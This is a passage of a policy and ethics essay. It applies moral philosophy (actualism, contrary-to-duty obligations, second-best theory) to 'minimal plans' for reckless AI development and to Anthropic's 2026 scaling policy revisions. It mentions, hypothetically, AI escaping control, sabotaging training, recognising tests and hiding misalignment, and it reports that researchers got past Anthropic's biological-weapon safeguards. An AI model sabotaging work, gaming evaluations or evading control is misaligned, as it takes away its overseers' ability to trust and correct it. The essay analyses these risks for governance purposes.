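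The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape their duties by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Under actualism, he should kill one person today. A developer could argue in the same way that it should release a dangerous model now because otherwise it would release a worse one next year, even though it does not need to release either.

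Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they had a partial answer. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separated evaluating options from choosing which options to compare, which depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". If the professor is only choosing between agreeing and declining, she should decline. If she is choosing what to do over the whole period, she should agree and write the review. A company can likewise ask whether to follow a minimal plan or improvise, and rightly choose the plan. That doesn't show whether following the plan is better than slowing down, because slowing down was not among the options it compared.

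A third view, securitism, treats as given only what the person can't control when deciding. If the professor could make a decision now that would lead her to write the review, she should make it and agree. If no decision now would have that effect, she should decline, because her future conduct is then as much outside her control as a stranger's. Critics think this still lets people with bad characters off too easily, but securitism gives people a reason to look for ways to bind themselves. A company that doubts it would keep a promise to pause next year can't simply plan on pausing, but it may be able to secure a pause today by giving outsiders the power to stop a training run.

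### Duties that begin when someone breaks another duty

People often have duties that would not exist if they had behaved better. For example, someone who has hurt a friend should apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls these contrary-to-duty obligations. A minimal plan gives advice of this kind: a company should not build AI recklessly, but if it does, it should take certain precautions.

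Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in formal logic. He described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact he doesn't go. The story is consistent, but the standard logic of obligation produces a contradiction from it. Since he ought to go, and ought to tell them if he goes, it follows that he ought to tell them. Since he doesn't go, it also follows that he ought not to tell them.

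José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed separating ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, the man ought to go and ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, but given his decision to stay at home, he actually ought not to tell them. It is unclear which duty is supposed to guide him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that both are ordinary duties that apply at different times. The duty to keep a promise lasts as long as the person can still keep it, and the duty to apologise begins once it is settled that they won't. On this reading, a company has a duty not to build AI recklessly for as long as it can still stop, even if it has a good minimal plan.

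Michael McKinsey ranked duties by how good their results would be. Suppose Ben has three buttons that would kill one, two and three people respectively, and he can easily leave them all alone. He ought to press none. If he won't do that, he ought to press the first, and failing that the second. He breaks all three duties if he presses the third button, but only one if he presses the first. A reckless company that follows a minimal plan is like Ben pressing the first button instead of the third. It does much less harm, but it still fails in its main duty. This fits Shlegeris's position, since he recommended a plan while calling the risk it left totally unacceptable.

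### The gentle murder paradox

In 1984 James Forrester found an argument that seems to turn advice about how to do wrong into a duty to do it. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets it out in these steps:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. It ought to be the case that, if Smith murders Jones, he murders him gently.
3. So if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
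4. Smith does murder Jones.
5. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
6. If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones.
7. So Smith ought to murder Jones.
8. This contradicts the first step.

Step 3 relies on the principle that if *p* ought to lead to *q*, then once *p* is true, *q* ought to be true. Step 7 relies on inheritance, the principle that if something is a duty, whatever logically follows from doing it is also a duty. Step 8 relies on the principle that nobody can have a duty both to do something and not to do it.

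Forrester suspected that inheritance was at fault, and the principle causes trouble elsewhere too. It implies that a person with a duty to post a letter has a duty to post it or burn it, which they could fulfil by burning it. It also implies that if someone has a duty to help a man who has been robbed, the man ought to have been robbed. Logicians who reject inheritance can accept that Smith ought to murder Jones gently without concluding that he ought to murder him. But they need a replacement, because people often rely on inheritance, for example when they infer a duty to cook from a duty to go home and cook.

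Others reject the argument at step 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives the example of someone who is going to kill his mother. He can avoid killing her at all, and so can avoid killing her gently, and it seems absurd that his plan to kill her could oblige him to kill her gently. Many logicians therefore hold that a conditional duty becomes unconditional only when its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now prevent it. Smith's murder is not settled while he can still put down the weapon.

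Joaquin rejects the way Forrester states the paradox. He thinks "ought" applies to instructions such as "Smith, don't murder Jones" and not to descriptions of what Smith does, so the first two steps are confused. He also reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

If "build AI recklessly" replaces "murder Jones" and "with these precautions" replaces "gently", the argument seems to show that a company ought to build AI recklessly. Nobody who writes a minimal plan believes this, but a company could publicly make a similar claim, that experts who explained how to build dangerous AI must approve of building it.

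Rejecting inheritance lets the researchers say that the company ought to build with precautions without implying that it ought to build. The rule about settled conditions goes further, since under it the company has a duty to stop while it still can and no duty to build with precautions, although building without them would be worse. Once some of the damage cannot be undone, the duty to limit it becomes unconditional. For instance, if thieves have already copied a dangerous model, the company ought to help contain the copies, and saying so does not endorse the decision to train the model.

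This is a reason for authors to keep the condition in every recommendation. "If you will not stop, monitor the model" doesn't suggest that training the model was acceptable, whereas a bare list of monitoring methods might. A lobbyist can still quote half the sentence, but the full sentence makes it easier to show that the quotation is misleading.

### Why the best plan for bad conditions may look different

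A minimal plan can fail if it is written by cutting down the ideal plan until a hurried company would accept what's left. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained why in their 1956 paper "The General Theory of Second Best". They showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the ideal outcome, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. In a textbook example, breaking up a monopoly that pollutes would normally help customers by lowering prices and raising output. But if the government can't limit pollution, higher output also means dirtier air, and keeping the monopoly may be better.

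One of Smith's examples has a similar structure. A driver called Jones is behind a slow truck in a tunnel where changing lanes is illegal. These are her options, from best to worst:

| Does she change lanes? | Does she accelerate? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Traffic flows normally |
| Yes | Yes | Some disruption |
| Yes | No | More disruption |
| No | Yes | She hits the truck |

Jones should accelerate if she is going to change lanes, but if she accelerates and then stays in her lane, she gets the worst result. Some advice in minimal plans could be just as dangerous out of context. Clymer's advice to advance at close to full speed makes sense, if at all, only for a company whose rivals won't slow down. If those rivals stopped and the company kept following the advice, the company would be restarting the race.

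The roadmap by Larsen and Greenblatt is an example of a second-best plan. A company with ten years to spare could pause for a long time at every stage, but one with a lead of only a few months normally does better to save most of that time for a late stage, as the roadmap recommends, because stronger AI gets more safety work done in each month of the pause. Suppose that AI leaves the pace of safety research unchanged at an early stage, doubles it at a middle stage and triples it at a late one. Dividing six months evenly among the three stages would yield 12 months of work at the original pace, while spending all six at the late stage would yield 18.

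This adds danger along the way, since the company passes quickly through stages at which its AI might already escape control. Larsen and Greenblatt accept that danger to have more time later. They would slow down earlier if the company had a large lead, if its methods of control were likely to fail before the late stage, or if Chinese progress depended mostly on stolen American models and methods.

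Human approval is another case where a scaled-down ideal may do harm. Under careful conditions, people can sensibly approve every important decision an AI makes. In a race, the AI may work so fast that people approve decisions they no longer understand. Larsen and Greenblatt expect companies to drift into this position, handing over power in practice while believing they have kept it. They would rather have a company measure when its AI becomes capable of taking over, test whether it is trustworthy and then hand over power deliberately. This is a different plan from keeping people in charge, rather than a weaker version of it, and its wisdom depends on how good the tests are.

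The theory of the second best doesn't show that any particular departure from the ideal is an improvement. Each one needs its own argument, or a company could use the theory to excuse whatever it already wanted to do. The theory also applies only when the planner can't remove the obstacle. A government that could limit pollution has no good reason to protect the monopoly, and Jones can't justify accelerating by pointing out that she is about to change lanes, because she can stay in her lane.

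### An outside researcher, an employee and a chief executive

Suppose Professor Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree to the review. The friend knows she would never write it, so he should probably tell her to decline. Possibilists think she ought to agree, but they can accept that he should say this, because he also has to do the best he can and nothing he says will get the review written. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, imagined a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

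So actualists and possibilists can both let an outside researcher treat other people's recklessness as a fact. A researcher who can't stop a company may write a plan for it, provided the forecast of recklessness is sound and the plan doesn't do too much to make it come true. The researcher also has an advantage over the friend in Feldman's version of possibilism, who may have to give false advice. The researcher can write that the company ought to stop and then explain what it should do if it won't.

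An employee may treat reckless development as given when making some decisions but not others. Shlegeris's ten worried employees can treat their company's haste as fixed when they choose which monitoring tool to build, because their choice won't affect the schedule. But suppose a manager asks them how long a safety test should take. If they need three weeks but ask for three days because they expect a refusal, they have helped to set the reckless schedule. Employees acting together can also change things that none of them could change alone, as Parfit's work on joint harm would suggest, so a group should take less as given than each of its members would.

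Employees can also be in the professor's position. Someone might join a frontier developer to make it safer, intending to resign if the company crosses a certain line. The best course may be to join, help and leave at the right moment, and the worst may be to join and stay after the line has been crossed, because the employee's skill then serves a project they think nobody should pursue. People who expect that friends, salary and shares would keep them there should either decline the job or find a way to bind themselves to leaving. They could write down the line before they start, tell people who would hold them to it and avoid depending on the shares.

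A company's leaders have the weakest claim to treat recklessness as given. They can take it as a fact that certain rivals will race, if the evidence supports it, but they have to decide whether their own company will. Some cases fall in between. A chief executive may believe that the board would replace anyone who slowed down, but should ask the board before relying on that belief. Rivals' plans may also depend on what the company does. The defenders' argument can't give leaders good reasons to continue, but it can help them choose precautions once they have found such reasons.

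Before continuing, leaders would have to rule out the roadmap's option of stopping and letting rivals overtake them, which Larsen and Greenblatt call "self immolation". They warn that the obvious argument against stopping, that rivals probably wouldn't use the company's safety research, is potentially self-serving and that people should be careful about making it. They compare stopping to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was plainly right even though the Nazis would have found someone less scrupulous to replace anyone who refused. The comparison is unfair to a company that is reducing the danger, since nobody made the Holocaust less likely by taking part in it. But it is a reminder that people doing terrible things have found it reasonable to argue that someone worse would replace them.

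A rough calculation shows how much the argument about rivals can matter. Suppose a leading company can continue under a minimal plan with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that governments become alarmed and bring about careful conditions, which lower the risk to 5 per cent. Otherwise a rival takes the lead, and the risk is 10 per cent if the rival uses the company's research and 30 per cent if it doesn't.

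| Chance that the rival uses the research | Risk if the company stops | Risk if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.4% | 20% |
| 30% | 20.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 17% | 20% |

At 30 per cent the two choices are almost equally dangerous, so the decision depends on a guess about how a competitor would behave. The company's leaders would lose money, status and influence by stopping, and they can make continuing look safer by guessing 10 per cent instead of 50. They should therefore get the estimate from people who would lose nothing if the company stopped, and ask the company's rivals what research they would use.

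## Applying the tests to Anthropic's 2026 safety policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Much like defenders of minimal plans, it reasoned that rivals would probably carry on, so a policy it could follow alone would do more good than a stricter one it could not. The decision is a useful test case because Anthropic published the old and new texts, the person who led the change wrote a long defence of it, and later events give some idea of how the new policy is working.

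### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the commitments it was replacing had an if-then form. If a model crossed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Some of the later safeguards would probably be too hard for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

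The promise to pause was always conditional. Karnofsky had worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to develop the idea of such policies. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for a company that thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else. The company could then continue, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was no longer developing AI safely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic's own policy also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

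### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would become less able to do safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It has revised the policy at least four times since then. This is how the two lists compare in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8:

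| What AI becomes able to do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it thinks every developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Its AI does not make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend similar safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same for well-funded teams, which probably requires much stronger security |
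| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on its monitoring | Its AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models and publish the results | Neither a powerful state nor the company's own chief executive could use its AI to cause a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

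Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own for the first and third kinds of AI. For AI that automates research, the industry standard requires a result, but Anthropic's plan is a list of activities. Anthropic could complete all of them and still be unable to show that its AI was safe.

Anthropic puts its concrete goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are public targets that it grades itself on, not hard commitments, and it says it will try not to weaken a target merely because it can't meet it. By April it had launched the security projects and finished a report on data retention, according to its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a harder goal of finding as many serious jailbreaks with its own methods as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident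 of success when it set this goal in February, but it completed it in October, nearly three months early. The next targets include a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the danger remaining after its precautions and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high but continues partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These conditions answer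 some of Krueger's complaints about marginal risk, because Anthropic has to admit when the absolute risk is high. But as one of Karnofsky's readers noticed, the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop if the risks outweigh the benefits.

An appendix contains the promises that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

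| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
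| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival. Minimal plans are written for these reckless conditions, and Anthropic is free to pause in them but hasn't promised to.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

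The threshold for automated research already matters. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed because AI is doing the research, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. If developers normally increase computing power threefold in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold.

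Anthropic has repeatedly clarified this definition. In April it explained that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. These distinctions are reasonable, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company that keeps refining a threshold while approaching it.

Anthropic declared the threshold met despite the clarifications. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told potential investors it had based this conclusion on its overall progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

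Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the corresponding line would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause. Now it must do so only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they can all make a strong argument for safety and its precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic must get an outside review of its Risk Report if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and leaves out important information. The November finding was mostly about future models, so Anthropic may not need a review yet unless the Trust asks.

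Anthropic did slow down that month. Besides postponing the training run, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei described the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the law he was proposing.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He thinks a company works hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than the world record.

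Karnofsky's best example is the work on jailbreaks. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. Researchers prioritized them largely because of the policy. People across the company also had to build the classifiers into products, keep their running costs down and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort.

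Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed its value in a reply to Karnofsky. He thought that anyone could get a dangerous answer out of any model with about ten hours' work, far less than it takes to build a biological weapon. But his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's announcement had excluded. One of the researchers behind that example said that the team later got past the biological safeguards too, in about 40 hours, and that the vulnerability no longer exists. Another reader added that someone who tries many questions is easier to catch. The safeguards probably do more to stop amateurs than well-funded groups. That is still an achievement for the old policy, but it is little evidence about the risk of AI takeover.

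According to Karnofsky, the higher levels had the opposite effect. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need such protection within two years, but Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it by then without pausing, perhaps for years. The research organisation RAND has described the highest security level it defines as "currently not possible". Staff could either gamble on unlikely projects or make small improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

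The old policy also rewarded Anthropic for declaring its models safe. Admitting that a model had crossed a line could have been extremely damaging for the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he worried that the pressure would grow.

Karnofsky had also once imagined that a dangerous model would produce clear evidence that would persuade governments to act. Instead he found a wide "grey zone" where a company can't show that the risk is low but can't convince anyone else that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they would. Such studies take so long that more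 powerful models are available by the time they finish. He feared that a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, making later warnings less believable.

Finally, Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He says that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he won't name them. His claim is plausible, but it doesn't prove his conclusion, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome the chance to race alone. He needs evidence that these companies would also refuse a pause that bound everyone, as the disbelieving rival would, and he doesn't give any.

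### What the critics say

Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it could not abandon its commitments when tempted to. Some also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from states. Habryka had replied that such protection was unachievable and that the company would change the standard before it had to meet it, which turned out to be right.

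Evan Hubinger, one of the employees, had insisted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. He now replied that he had been describing the text as it stood, not predicting that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

Another reader said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and he had seen surprisingly few details of who promised what to whom. It is fair to ask for those details, but Habryka did supply some about Hubinger. Anthropic had the right to change the policy, but employees who used it to reassure outsiders should have told them how easily it might change.

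The same reader thought that the pressure to understate risks showed that Anthropic could not govern itself, and that the company had responded by removing the penalty for admitting risks. The reader also argued, against Karnofsky, that a company has more reason to be careful in the grey zone, where nobody can tell how dangerous a model is. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure doesn't prove that a company is badly governed, and that a stricter commitment isn't always safer.

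The November announcement gives him some support. He had hoped that Anthropic would find it easier to admit meeting its own threshold if no automatic pause was attached, and it did admit this. But the admission appeared in a document for investors, and a company can get into serious legal trouble for hiding important facts from investors, so Anthropic might have made the same admission under the old policy.

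Several readers objected that Anthropic treated the political climate as something it could not influence. One argued that if incentives were forcing the company to abandon measures that might save humanity, its leaders should be "screaming from the rooftops", and that Amodei in particular should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Others replied that Anthropic already supported regulation, paid for political campaigns in favour of it and opposed attempts to stop states from passing their own laws. A critic answered that none of this would force the company to make a costly decision.

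That answer has been less convincing since November, when Amodei proposed letting the government block training runs. But he still calls a pause undesirable, so he has not done what his critics asked.

### The benefit

The new policy should do well on a, the probability that a company follows a plan. Anthropic wrote it for itself, chose goals it thought it could reach, and has reached several of them. But a company can also reach its goals by choosing easy ones. Anthropic could meet the goal "Launch ambitious security projects" without making anything more secure. The jailbreak goal was more demanding because it required outperforming hundreds of outsiders.

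The evidence on r, the fall in risk, is much thinner. The policy doesn't estimate how much its measures reduce the risk of takeover. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does at least set out the company's argument in steps that outsiders can check. For example, the company judges it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. But the report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case good test results would be weaker evidence.

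Karnofsky's case depends on how likely Anthropic is to carry out each policy and how much each would then lower the world's risk. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the new policy has a 90 per cent chance of being carried out and would then lower the risk by 2 points, an expected reduction of 1.8 points. Suppose also that the old policy would have lowered it by 6 points if Anthropic had kept its promise, perhaps because a pause would have alarmed governments. The old policy would then have been better if Anthropic had more than a 30 per cent chance of keeping that promise.

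Karnofsky would put that chance much lower, because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier developer pause for long. He would also dispute the 6 points, since he thinks a pause in the grey zone could backfire. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing its own estimate of what each Roadmap goal achieves.

### The baseline

The new policy looks best if Anthropic would otherwise have kept the old one until it became inconvenient and then dropped it in a hurry. That could have happened this November, less than nine months after the change. Karnofsky thought a last-minute retreat would have sent rivals a worse signal than a planned revision. He also doubted that invoking an escape clause would have alarmed anyone, because Anthropic would still have been in the grey zone.

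GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* seems to use a similar baseline. GovAI's researchers think being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that a company won't follow. They welcome the Roadmap and Risk Reports for improving transparency, though both rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

A more demanding baseline for version 3.0 is the old promise plus the new reports. Karnofsky says the Roadmap could not have worked alongside the old policy, because staff would not have known whether to pursue achievable goals or the much harder safeguards that would make the risk very low. He admits the Risk Reports conflicted less with the old policy, though he thinks the threat of a pause would have distorted them. Anthropic had already published a similar report under that policy in May 2025, and both he and the company found it useful. So the reports are a benefit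 of version 3.0, but it isn't clear that Anthropic had to drop the promise to get them.

It would help to know what the board would have done if the old policy had still been in force when the company met its threshold. Minutes or internal memos might show whether anyone seriously prepared for a pause. Without them, outsiders have to rely on Karnofsky's account, which is detailed but comes from someone who wanted the change.

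### The fixity of the race

Anthropic's leaders expected at least some rivals to continue development whatever Anthropic did. No leading developer had made a long pause before February 2026, which supported that expectation. The evidence since then is more mixed. OpenAI has held back some training, and Altman has discussed a voluntary pause with his staff, so at least one major rival may prefer a slower race. Karnofsky did say that the situation could change.

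The policy allows only a limited response to such a change. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks best, and in 3.4 it says it would strongly consider doing so. But its promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If three rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three did would be only 51 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what precautions competitors take.

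The policy doesn't promise that Anthropic will join a pause if the other leading developers agree to one and let inspectors verify it. Anthropic would lose nothing by making this promise if its rivals are as determined to race as Karnofsky believes. If they are in a stag hunt instead, the promise would give them some of the assurance they need to pause. Karnofsky says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, so he might not object to the substance of such a promise. He might still object to the wording, since he thinks badly designed commitments do harm.

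Karnofsky also argues that a company that pauses first and falls behind may lose influence over the others, because a proposal to slow down is most credible when it comes from the leader. This argument has some force, and other companies did respond when Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was near the front. But a company could use the same argument to put off pausing forever. Karnofsky has written a private document describing the circumstances in which a unilateral pause would make sense. If he published it, outsiders could check whether those circumstances ever arise.

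### The effect on rivals and governments

Rival developers might read the new policy, conclude that Anthropic will not pause first, and race harder. One critic compared the old promise to nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate may prevent the first attack even though carrying it out would help nobody. Similarly, a believable promise to stop might have discouraged developers from starting a race. The comparison is imperfect because retaliation hurts the attacker, while a pause by Anthropic would give its rivals more customers. The promise could therefore have restrained only rivals that wanted to avoid a race.

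GovAI's researchers worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because those companies would never have paused anyway, and he hopes they will copy the reports instead. Even before Anthropic's change, several of them had clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor did.

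Still, the change would help only if its feedback effect were small. Suppose that in reckless conditions, the new policy lowers the risk by half a point more than the old one. With the other figures from the earlier example, the benefit would disappear if the change made reckless conditions just 1.6 points more likely.

Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude that companies' safety standards are empty talk, or that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. He considered both mostly true, so he saw little value in hiding them. A reader raised a more concrete problem. New laws in California and New York require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them, so a company that removes a promise from its framework may also escape a legal duty. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, and a lawyer would have to compare it with the safety policy to tell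 whether the February change weakened anything enforceable.

Washington has taken more interest in AI safety since February, but the Hugging Face break-in is a much more likely cause than Anthropic's policy. To find the policy's effect, researchers would have to check whether rivals cite it when they weaken their commitments and whether officials cite it when they argue for or against a law.

### Who is making the argument

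Karnofsky predicts that no frontier developer will pause for long. That includes his own employer, Anthropic, whose leaders can't treat the prediction as a forecast about other people. When they compare the two policies, for instance, they can't count a low chance that Anthropic would have kept its promise as a reason to drop the promise, because that chance was largely up to them.

Anthropic also has a better argument, that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good even if it were willing to pause. Outsiders can test this claim because it is about the consequences of pausing. However, one reader warned against treating caution and recklessness as permanent traits of developers. A cautious company that speeds up to match reckless rivals is no longer cautious, and its participation loses much of its value to the world.

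The people making the argument also have a lot to gain from it. Another reader was astonished that the long discussion had barely mentioned money, since Amodei would probably become a billionaire when Anthropic went public. Karnofsky's marriage to the company's president gives him a similar interest. That is a good reason to want a second opinion from someone with nothing at stake, though it doesn't make him wrong, and he himself gave reasons why he might be.

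Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a training run. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final decision about a model, subject to the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role.

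If Anthropic's leaders doubt that they would keep a promise to pause, they could give someone else the power to enforce it, for example by letting the Trust block a training run when reviewers find the risk unacceptable. Karnofsky is wary of giving reviewers too much influence while the practice is so new, because the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable verdict. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review at any time, so it could already take the smaller step of asking reviewers whether Anthropic should continue towards the models it expects to cross its own threshold.
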